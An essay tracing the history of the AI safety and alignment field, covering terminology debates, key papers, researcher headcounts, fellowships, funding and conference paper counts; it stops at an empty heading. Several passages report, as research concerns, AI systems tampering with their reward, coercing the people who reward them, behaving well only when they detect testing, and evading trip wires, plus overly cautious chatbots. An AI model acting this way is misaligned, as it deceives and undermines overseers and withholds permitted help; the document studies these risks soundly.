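Earlier versions of most of these problems appear in the founding circle's writing. Amodei and Steinhardt had disliked Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, but the robot that blinds itself illustrates the same mistake on a smaller scale, since its designers wanted a clean office but rewarded only a sign of one. Amodei and colleagues described several ways this can happen. A measure may track the real goal only until a system optimizes hard for it. If busy cleaning uses a lot of bleach and the designers reward bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. A more capable agent could tamper with whatever computes its reward, which researchers already called wireheading. If a person hands out the reward, the agent has an incentive to "coerce or harm" that person. This is the closest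 Amodei and colleagues come to the fears in *Superintelligence*.

The vase represents everything a designer forgot to mention. Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous for the same reason, because its goal leaves out other things that matter. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong at Oxford asked how to give an AI system a preference for having little impact. Amodei and colleagues showed why that preference is hard to specify. The simplest approach is to subtract from the robot's reward a penalty *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the world's present state and its state when the robot started. But a robot with that penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better penalty compares the world with how it would have turned out if the robot had stood still. But a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely stop. Its designers must also decide whether a spinning fan counts as constant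 or as constantly changing.

Oversight is similar to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which was based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but it is more modest. Its ideal measure is how happy a user would be after examining the robot's work for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot must learn quicker signs of the user's happiness, and learn when to trust them. Distributional shift is a problem Yudkowsky had already raised when he doubted that past tests could be trusted once circumstances changed. Safe exploration has the weakest link to the founding circle. Engineers had studied it for years, for instance in robot helicopters, and it resembles existential risk only in that some mistakes leave no chance to learn from them.

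*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did not mention extinction. It called superintelligent agents with the wrong goals an "extreme scenario" that people did not need to invoke to have a productive discussion. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced the paper on Google's research blog and described most earlier debate as "very hypothetical and speculative". Leaving out extinction suited the audience. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed how often researchers insisted that talks cover only short-term issues.

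"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still had ties to the founders. It credits MIRI with studying several of the same issues at "a more philosophical level", and its acknowledgements include Holden Karnofsky, Toby Ord and Marcello Herreshoff, who had also been at the 2012 workshop. The paper presents its problems as likely to grow as systems become more autonomous, but researchers could work on them whether they feared extinction or found the idea silly.

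*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small simulated worlds and tested two learning algorithms in them. Both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they failed where that reward left out part of what the designers wanted. This was expected, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for handling such omissions.

### From "safety" to "alignment"

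Krueger regards *Concrete Problems* as part of a campaign for respectability. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 because it also covered problems such as stopping driverless cars from crashing. He thinks the effort partly succeeded, but that the term then no longer referred specifically to the risk of extinction. Krueger was later a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, and recalls that his counterpart there, Yarin Gal, applied the label "AI safety" to himself but not "existential safety".

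The longer phrase, "existential safety", was an attempt to restore the narrow meaning. Krueger and Andrew Critch of Berkeley used it in the title of a 2020 paper, and *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) welcomed their distinction between existential safety and safety in general. The term "long-term safety" had made a similar distinction, but it implied that the danger was far off, which Krueger never believed.

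The word "safety" later became politically contentious as well. Early work on language models had tried to reduce racial and gender bias, and Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests used this to present all of AI safety as "wokeness". Some people began to say "AI security" instead, and in 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In ordinary use, "security" suggests hostile people more than accidents. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had listed security as a related subject, concerned with what an attacker can do to a machine-learning system.

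"Alignment" entered the field in 2014. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong post, traces it to an essay by Stuart Russell that November on "the value alignment problem". MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. In the discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that Russell had suggested the word to the institute, but another participant asked Russell, who said he had not coined the name. MIRI dropped "value" from the phrase so that people would not mistake learning human values for the whole problem.

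"Alignment" had a very wide meaning early on. *AI alignment*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, covered the whole question of how to build advanced AI that leads to good outcomes. It compared alignment to pointing a rocket in the right direction, but it also included forecasts of how fast AI might gain abilities. Taken literally, this definition would include much capabilities research, since making a system more capable can also improve its results.

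Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (April 2018) gave a much narrower definition, in which an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. A system that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, is still aligned, because it is mistaken about the facts but its motive is fine. By the same reasoning, an aligned system could accidentally build an unaligned one. The definition leaves out what people ought to want. It also leaves out precautions such as locking a system in a secure box, which limit the damage from bad motives without changing them. Christiano admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what a motive is in software. Selecting a system for some result does not necessarily give it that motive, just as evolution selected people for reproductive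 success without making reproduction everyone's aim.

Four years later, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called GPT-3's training objective "misaligned", because predicting the next word on a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper measured alignment by asking hired labellers whether they preferred answers from GPT-3 or from an improved version, InstructGPT. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%), but it was not significantly less biased.

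Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values". But Christiano's definition concerned what a system is trying to do, and labellers could see only what it did. An ordinary machine-learning researcher could now improve alignment as labellers judged it in a few months and report the gain in a table. Established researchers also used the word this way. Christiano and John Schulman, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems*, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

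Some people in the older community noticed that the meaning of "alignment" was changing. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a 2022 post, preferred "alignment" to "safety" but warned that "the semantic treadmill" was affecting it too. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) defined alignment as how far a system acts as its developer intended, and described work on it as important for commerce as well as for safety. Krueger wrote in his 2021 thesis that "alignment" was the more specific term for work on existential risk. More recently, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

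### Four meanings and one chatbot

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger separates several things that people now call alignment. To see how much they differ, suppose a property company runs a chatbot for landlords. A landlord asks it for a letter that will frighten an elderly tenant into leaving before she learns that the law allows her to stay, and the chatbot writes an excellent one.

A chatbot that helps a landlord carry out an unlawful eviction is aligned with its user's intent. If the company that developed it had told it never to help with unlawful evictions, it is not aligned with the developer's intent. It also fails at value alignment by almost anyone's account of human values, including the tenant's. Refusing would have gone against the landlord's intent but satisfied the tenant's values. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes calling the problem of getting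 a system to do what its owner intends "aimability" and the problem of choosing good goals "goalcraft", and holds that almost all technical work on alignment concerns aimability.

Suppose the company retrains the chatbot until it refuses a thousand requests of this kind. The company has seen only its answers, so it can't tell whether the chatbot has learned something about tenants' rights or only to refuse when certain words appear. A much more capable system might refuse only when it can tell that someone is testing it. Krueger calls finding out which of these is true the assurance problem, and thinks it may be much harder than producing the good behaviour. Engineers could also solve the assurance problem without giving the chatbot good values. If they could verify that it obeys every order, they would know exactly what it does, but the tenant would be no better off.

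The broadest use of "alignment" covers all work to prevent an AI catastrophe. A chatbot that passed every test so far could still contribute to one, because much depends on whose intentions and values it follows. Krueger and his co-authors have argued that humanity could gradually lose control if AI systems faithfully serve companies that care about profit and not about people. Obedient AI systems would also help people planning a coup. A treaty limiting the most powerful systems, meanwhile, might make catastrophe less likely without changing the chatbot.

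Krueger thinks these confusions all make the situation look better than it is. A company calls its model aligned because it usually follows instructions, and the public concludes that someone has shown it to be trustworthy. This danger is real, but the confusion can also cause needless alarm, as when people hear that a rude chatbot is "misaligned" and think it wishes them harm. In December 2022 Christiano wrote about a different misunderstanding in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. He feared that companies would use alignment methods to make extremely cautious chatbots, and that irritated users would turn against the whole idea of alignment.

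### Whether "safety" should be narrow

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it would be a mistake to narrow "safety" again. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and use of AI. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, covers work on bias and privacy as well as work on extinction. It excludes some subjects, such as how AI might make new forms of political representation possible, because that work does not aim to reduce harm.

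Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but find that these researchers often act on a different one. Under what they call the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophes from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, research counts as AI safety only if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is. They compare the three definitions by asking which best explains why the work that everyone already calls AI safety belongs together, and which would do most to reduce harm.

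Their argument about explanation is strong. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as preference training work the same way whether the harm is large or small. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. A definition limited to future catastrophe would leave out much of the field's everyday work, while one limited to engineering would exclude philosophical work such as Bostrom's argument about why machines might gather resources.

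To compare how well the definitions serve to reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each of which uses one definition to choose projects and advise politicians. The broad community ranks every project by how much harm it is expected to prevent, whereas the others exclude some projects or give them lower priority before comparing them. One objection is that catastrophic risks would get less attention in the broad community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it does not.

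This reply assumes that the broad community can rank projects correctly. But communities have to rely on the evidence they have, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A funder comparing a project that measurably reduces toxic answers with one whose effect on extinction risk is a guess could easily choose the first even if the second mattered more. Krueger's history of the word since 2015 gives some reason to expect this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can answer that a narrow definition has practical drawbacks too, since a company could talk about future catastrophes while resisting rules on present harms. They recommend that researchers on both kinds of harm publish in the same places, that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders stop expecting applicants to mention catastrophe.

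### A lost problem or a testable one

One reading of this history is that the field turned away from its core problem. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts making a product such as Anthropic's chatbot Claude behave well with making it safe to build a mind far more capable than people. It argues that the product work attracts more effort because AI companies know how to hire for it, experiments give quick answers, the results make money, and funders can tell who is making progress. The post estimates that the number of people worldwide working on the main questions about superintelligence is in the "mid tens", but this is a guess and depends on a strict view of what those questions are.

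Scientists normally assume that they can repeat a test and that the thing they are testing is not trying to mislead them. The post's central argument is that both assumptions could fail with a superhuman system. The system could fake the data if it recognised a test, and a bad enough failure would leave nobody to run the test again.

The Gradient's 2023 essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, written from outside the founding circle, reaches a similar conclusion about products. It finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main alignment methods are so good for building things people will buy, and compares preference training to a focus group. It reports that ChatGPT and Claude, asked to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both called her Mei and made her shy, studious and diligent. The essay argues that training had taught the models to avoid slurs without removing the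 underlying stereotypes, though two answers are thin evidence for that. It also has little sympathy for the founders, regarding talk of extinction as a kind of advertising for AI and calling for more attention to who lets algorithms make important decisions.

The more favourable reading is that a speculative problem became testable. No experiment could have settled Yudkowsky's argument with Steinhardt in 2013. By 2017, researchers could watch an agent collect its reward without doing the intended task, and by 2022 they could measure how much a given training method helped. Christiano worried about the word's reputation, but he also valued current models for testing techniques, especially ones for making systems honest before they know things that people cannot check. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper shared Christiano's worry about a backlash but denied that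 work on existential safety is separate from work on present systems.

The disagreement is about whether methods that work on systems people can supervise will keep working on systems they cannot. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a model that follows a written constitution and helps build successors, each of which holds the same convictions more deeply. The commenter asked for evidence that this would fail, and another commenter asked for evidence that it would succeed. The post's author conceded that the post had not explained why each current method would fail with very strong models, and accepted another commenter's terms, "local" and "asymptotic" alignment, as more exact. Local alignment holds under conditions that researchers already know. Asymptotic alignment would justify growing confidence as systems do more of the work themselves.

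The 2016 texts fit the favourable reading better than the 2022 ones. Amodei and colleagues suggested trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that would reveal a system trying to cheat, and warned that a capable enough agent might "see through" them and do its damage less obviously. The labellers' scores for InstructGPT contain no such check, so a model whose goal is to help and one that has only learned what labellers like could both win 85% of the comparisons.

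## Counts of people, training places and money

Counts of alignment researchers depend on how "alignment" is defined. Stephen McAleese, who made the most detailed public headcounts, counted people whose work aims to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, a narrow definition that excludes most research on bias or driverless cars. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time count as one. He estimated that there were about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and governance in 2022. His estimates for 2025 were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

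### How McAleese counted

Both times, McAleese listed organisations, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profile and published research, and then made what he called an intuitive guess. In 2022 he also went through everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a research site run alongside LessWrong. That added about 80 people from outside the listed organisations. His 2025 technical list has 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 FTEs. The non-technical list has 49 organisations and 500 FTEs.

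Most other estimates from around 2022 were lower. Three put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 100, about 150, and 100 to 200. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated 300 people in technical and non-technical work combined, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. McAleese's total was higher partly because his list of organisations was longer.

Individual entries in such lists can be badly wrong. The 2025 technical list included Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The total falls to 594 or 564, depending on which row is deleted. In 2022 a reader checked the non-technical list and argued that the total should be about 55 people, not 93. McAleese then removed two organisations that had no full-time researchers and cut several other entries. He kept 10 people at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, although the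 reader had heard of far fewer there.

The 2025 count is the latest complete one. If technical work kept growing by 21% to 26% a year, the total for 2026 would be roughly 730 to 760 FTEs, but this is only an extrapolation.

### How fast the field grew

An increase from 300 technical FTEs to 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year, while the curve McAleese fitted to his 2025 data rises 21% a year. The gap is far wider for non-technical work, where an increase from 100 to 500 is growth of 71% a year, compared with about 30% in his fitted trend. The totals come from two lists drawn up three years apart, but each fitted trend uses only the 2025 list, projected back to 2010. The rates should roughly agree if the two lists covered the same kinds of organisation.

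If the number of non-technical FTEs grew 30% a year to reach 500 in 2025, there were about 230 in 2022, more than twice what McAleese found at the time. He probably used broader criteria in 2025, since he was counting researchers in 2022 and the later list also includes advocacy. The technical list seems to have broadened too. Working back from the 67 organisations active in 2025 at the fitted 24% a year gives about 35 in 2022, but the list from that year had 20 with founding dates.

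Some of the non-technical growth is surely real. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who had tagged their profiles "AI governance", and by 2025 there were more than 300. Researchers choose their own tags, and many who use this one may have no interest in existential risk. Still, a sixfold increase makes it hard to attribute the whole jump from 100 to 500 to a longer list.

The figures for earlier years have a different problem, because McAleese's 2025 model assigns each organisation its present staff in every year since its founding. He credited Google DeepMind with 30 FTEs, so the model counts 30 safety researchers there in 2010, the year the company was founded. For 2015 the model gave about 50 technical FTEs across the field. Someone who was around at the time recalled at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

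These inflated early figures make growth look slower than it was. Growth from 50 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 is 28% a year, but it is 35% if the starting figure is 30. The model also assumes that organisations never grow, so its total rises only when somebody founds a new one. This explains why the fitted growth rate for people (21%) is so close to the rate for organisations (24%). McAleese's 2022 model assumed that each organisation grew linearly from its founding, which is more realistic for most of them but fits badly where an organisation expands quickly and then levels off.

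Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years between the two counts. His estimate for 2016 rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. If each new search finds people who had already been working for years, the latest one must also be missing some. The reader suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025. But McAleese pointed out that some of the upward revision came from the change of model, so past revisions are a poor guide to how many people he still missed.

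A better reason to think the 2025 total is too low is that McAleese estimated the numbers at AI companies largely from their published research and counted only teams that work on safety full-time. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and others were surprised at how low his figure for Anthropic was. McAleese acknowledged that his total might leave out many employees who work on safety some of the time.

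He also left out people who would say they work on alignment but are not trying to reduce existential risk. An engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions does alignment in the sense OpenAI used for InstructGPT, but counts like his exclude her. The headcounts therefore cannot test Krueger's claim that most newcomers arrived because alignment methods made language models useful. They show that the group committed to something like the founders' concern grew from a few dozen people to around a thousand in a decade.

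The companies building AI grew even faster. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% growth a year. Many of those employees do neither safety nor capabilities research. But even if dedicated safety work grew by 35% a year, its share of the AI workforce was probably shrinking.

### Training programmes

In 2012 the Singularity Institute found new researchers through LessWrong, summer visits and personal contacts. By 2026 a newcomer could choose among dozens of courses and fellowships. The best-known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which gives participants a mentor and twelve weeks of full-time research in Berkeley or London. One observer recalled that it had about 31 fellows in summer 2022. The AI news publication Transformer reported in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years and that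 MATS was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

Fellowships pay well for early-career positions, and far more than the Singularity Institute paid its visiting fellows. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), MATS offers $1,250 a week, help with housing and another $2,000 a week for computing. It also offers up to 30 people a year a residency of six months to two years, with salaries of $155,000 to $285,000.

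The map includes a May 2026 estimate that selective full-time programmes accept 3% to 10% of applicants and part-time remote ones closer to 20%. The estimate for Anthropic's fellowship is about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, which works out at about 32 people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports that the foundation chose 14 doctoral students, about 6%, from 240 applications, 35% more than the year before.

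These rates exaggerate how many people the field turns away, because one person can apply to ten programmes and be rejected ten times. They also do not show how many of the rejected applicants could have done the work. They do show that interest among early-career people grew much faster than the number of places. A twentyfold rise in three years is growth of about 170% a year, far above any estimate of growth in the number of people employed.

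Part-time programmes take in more people. SPAR, which matches trainees with mentors for part-time research, listed 137 projects for its spring round (SPAR 2026). Even with one trainee per project, that round would equal more than a fifth of the technical researchers McAleese counted the year before. At annual growth of 21% to 26%, the technical field adds only about 130 to 160 FTEs a year. Many trainees must therefore leave the field, go on to another programme or take jobs that his count misses.

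Established academics now supervise some of these trainees. Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun, computer scientists at Berkeley, proposed a SPAR project to detect signs of deception and power-seeking in a model's internal activity and interrupt them before the model acts. The field's founders had also worried about power-seeking machines.

The projects that fellowships offer shape what new researchers learn. Garg collected the projects and mentor streams listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled them by theme in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on 2 December 2026. He had been applying for short-term research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and came to see each project as a bet on where the field should train people. He first discusses mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining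 its internal parts.

Interpretability was also among the three largest categories in McAleese's 2025 technical list, by number of both people and organisations. Judgements about what would reduce risk only partly explain its popularity. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two researchers quoted by Transformer, said demand from trainees and funders had drawn academics into the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

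It is harder to find out what becomes of the trainees. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* assembled profiles of more than 600 alumni, over 200 of them from MATS and only 11 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The profiles can be used to follow people from one fellowship to the next, but the analysis did not establish what share still worked in AI safety one, two or three years later. Another analyst reported a high share, similar to the one MATS gives for its own alumni, but told a surprised reader that the alumni had been sorted by eye, without a formal definition of working in AI safety. An alumnus who joined an AI company's product team could therefore be counted as working in AI safety or not.

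Even a reliable retention figure would not show how much a programme added, because MATS and the Anthropic fellowship choose people who are already able and determined, some of whom would have entered the field anyway. Comparing participants with applicants who only just missed a place would be more informative, and the programmes reject enough of these applicants to make that possible.

Some fellows have done useful research. In one project Anthropic describes, fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model developed the same preference, although nothing in the numbers referred to owls. Misaligned behaviour could also pass between models this way, even after careful filtering, but only when both started from the same base model. This matters for safety because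 companies often train new models on the output of older ones.

Most training places are for researchers, although many people who run programmes think the field has a greater shortage of people in other roles. There are now more alternatives. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by how prepared an applicant should be and whether the work is technical, political or general. Its most competitive level includes MATS, placements in Washington and fellowships in law.

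People can also enter the field without a fellowship if someone pays for their time. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker connected with effective altruism, used to make 100 to 200 mostly small grants a year, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025. It closed in August 2026. By then BlueDot Impact, a training organisation founded in 2022, had begun making small grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counted 1,276 by 1 November, worth $9.15 million, all but 27 of them made in 2026. The average is about $7,000, enough for a project or a few weeks of study but not for a change of career. BlueDot also offers up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, and it took over a similar programme from Coefficient Giving in September.

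### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

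The table gives figures for the nine largest funders in Manifund's bulletin, with Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | its own forecast in September |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | estimate; it was finalising over $130m in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | target in hiring material, since removed |
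| Macroscopic | $30m | up to $100m | its own plan, which includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | mostly published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m | forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | the bulletin's figure |

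With four smaller funders included, the bulletin's figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The second total is much less certain because it mixes completed grants with plans and counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. For example, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. The figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Philanthropic funding clearly rose steeply in 2026, though not necessarily threefold as the totals suggest.

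Sources give different figures even for Coefficient Giving. Manifund gives a figure of $409 million for 2025 because it adds up two public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. Those lists are also incomplete. On 15 October 2026 they showed less than $290 million for the year so far and omitted the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving had ever made. Longterm Wiki (2026) repeats an older estimate of $336 million for 2017 to 2024, about 12% of the funder's giving. If that were right, half of the eight years' spending would have come in 2024. The estimate dates from January 2025, so it probably missed late grants or used a narrower category.

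Trace, a database from Manifund (2026), lists $2.8 billion in grants made since 2003 by more than 700 funders. However, AI assigned most of the labels used to decide which grants count as AI safety, and the database uses guesses where funders publish nothing.

Much of the new money goes to a few large organisations. Resolution, a new group led by Geoffrey Irving, describes the record grant in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The group wants alignment research to give more rigorous grounds for confidence. It is guaranteed $108 million, and the remaining $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Money committed in 2026 can therefore fund work until 2029, and some of it may never be paid out.

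Funding is now far larger than it was in the early years. The Future of Life Institute's $7 million of grants was a major event in 2015. In 2025 the institute made eight grants worth $7.08 million, which was little more than 1% of the money Manifund could trace that year.

Some of the original donors are still involved. Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to MIRI, is putting $34.1 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Jed McCaleb, another early MIRI donor, later set up a foundation that announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the money did not seem to have materialised.

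The field's support is less varied than the list of funders suggests. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. He and Tallinn are both among the backers of Lightcone Commons. A grantee with five funders can therefore still depend heavily on two or three fortunes. Transformer, which is mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, reports that a close-knit group of donors close to effective altruism also pays for training programmes such as MATS.

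There are signs that the donor base is widening. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported more than $200 million that year, across all causes, from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, more than double the year before. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* listed Schmidt Sciences and a university centre among the research institute's supporters, alongside the field's usual funders.

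AI companies have been slower to pay for outside research. Several of them support the AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with just over $10 million. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. By November 2026 the fund appeared to be winding down. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has far more to give but had still not published a list of the AI grants it described in June.

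### Money ahead of people

Between 2024 and 2026, Coefficient Giving's annual commitments rose about sixfold, while the number of technical researchers, growing at 26% a year, would have risen by less than 60%. The funder says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and it encourages grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries. Spending can therefore grow much faster than the number of people it funds.

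Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but could not find enough suitable people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, gave METR's staff as 35 and its top advertised salary as $503,000. METR researcher Neev Parikh said he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people.

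METR can be short of staff while MATS rejects many applicants, because METR competes for people who could work at a leading AI company. It offers them similar pay but no shares. It also refuses funding from those companies and their employees, to protect its independence. Its president, Chris Painter, thought more company staff might join if governments set clear rules for outside testing. If he is right, doubt about whether the work will have any official standing holds them back more than pay does.

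Growth at one organisation does not always mean growth for the field. Someone involved in METR's hiring said that only two or three of its employees had come from full-time jobs in technical AI safety. Another observer recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, either working on projects or looking for one. Both accounts could be right. A headcount would include many of those people as new researchers when METR hired them, although they had been trying to do this work for years.

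## Counts of papers at machine-learning conferences

Headcounts such as McAleese's leave out people who work on alignment for reasons other than existential risk. Many of those people publish at the big machine-learning conferences, which keep public records of every paper they accept. Three of the most important are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), which usually accept 20% to 30% of submissions. In 2026 a small team funded by a BlueDot grant used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers the three accepted from 2019 to mid-2026.

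The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities. "Safety" meant work on advanced AI systems and misalignment, whether or not the paper mentioned extinction or any other catastrophe. The model labelled 2,328 papers as safety, or 4.2% of the total.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
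|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The growth of the conferences explains very little of this increase. If safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. The team finished before NeurIPS 2026, so the 2026 row covers two conferences instead of three. The 2026 count is therefore too low, but the share can still be compared with earlier years because safety has a similar share at all three conferences.

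The number of safety papers had its sharpest relative rise between 2023 and 2024, from 101 to 370. Krueger's explanation might suggest an earlier rise, since GPT-3 came out in 2020 and OpenAI made InstructGPT its default in January 2022, yet safety's share of papers in 2022 was still only 1%. A paper often takes most of a year to get from first experiment to publication, so much of the work published in 2024 probably began after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Krueger may be right that usefulness drew people in, but most of them seem to have come only after a product had made that usefulness obvious. The statement on extinction appeared in the same period, and paper counts cannot separate its influence from ChatGPT's.

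A second study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), found almost the same curve in 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, including the same three. Safety's share was 0.5% in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, so the rise was not part of a general growth of concern about AI's harms. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes. But Silva and Oduro also ran a sample through Gemma 4, which is from a different model family. Its labels matched DeepSeek's 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but matched less reliably on whether that concern was a main goal of the paper or a side note.

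Some of the jump may have happened without anyone changing their interests. Silva and Oduro count a paper on fooling an image classifier as reliability but a paper on fooling a chatbot as safety. A specialist in such attacks who moved from images to chatbots would therefore have started adding to the safety count. Research on attacks and on resisting them makes up about a quarter of the safety papers in both studies, so this cannot explain the whole rise. However, the line between interpretability and older work on explaining what models do is similarly unclear.

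### Newcomers and the dedicated organisations

The first study also searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It looked at the authors' affiliations and the acknowledgements, and used a language model to check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to something on the list and four did not. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved had a link and 804 did not.

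Nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage, but the later totals suggest the same trend. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text had a link. In the years before 2026, about 450 of 1,350 did, or a third, compared with 16% in 2026.

The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would add fewer than 20 papers to the 150. The list of organisations is a bigger problem, because it included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mila, the Montreal institute where researchers work on every kind of deep learning. DeepMind staff alone wrote or co-wrote 107 safety papers. A list restricted to organisations set up mainly for safety would attribute even more of the growth to outsiders.

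Outsiders in this sense may still share the founders' worries. Someone who learned the subject on a fellowship and now writes from an ordinary university department would count as an outsider, unless the paper thanked a listed funder. The figures do show that the dedicated organisations no longer produce or pay for most of the safety research at these conferences. Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently thanked philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about one in twenty. The number of safety papers doubled in 2025, while the committed technical workforce grows by at most about 25% a year on McAleese's estimates. These numbers fit Krueger's claim that most newcomers came from outside the founders' circle, but they aren't evidence for or against his explanation of why.

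### What the papers are about

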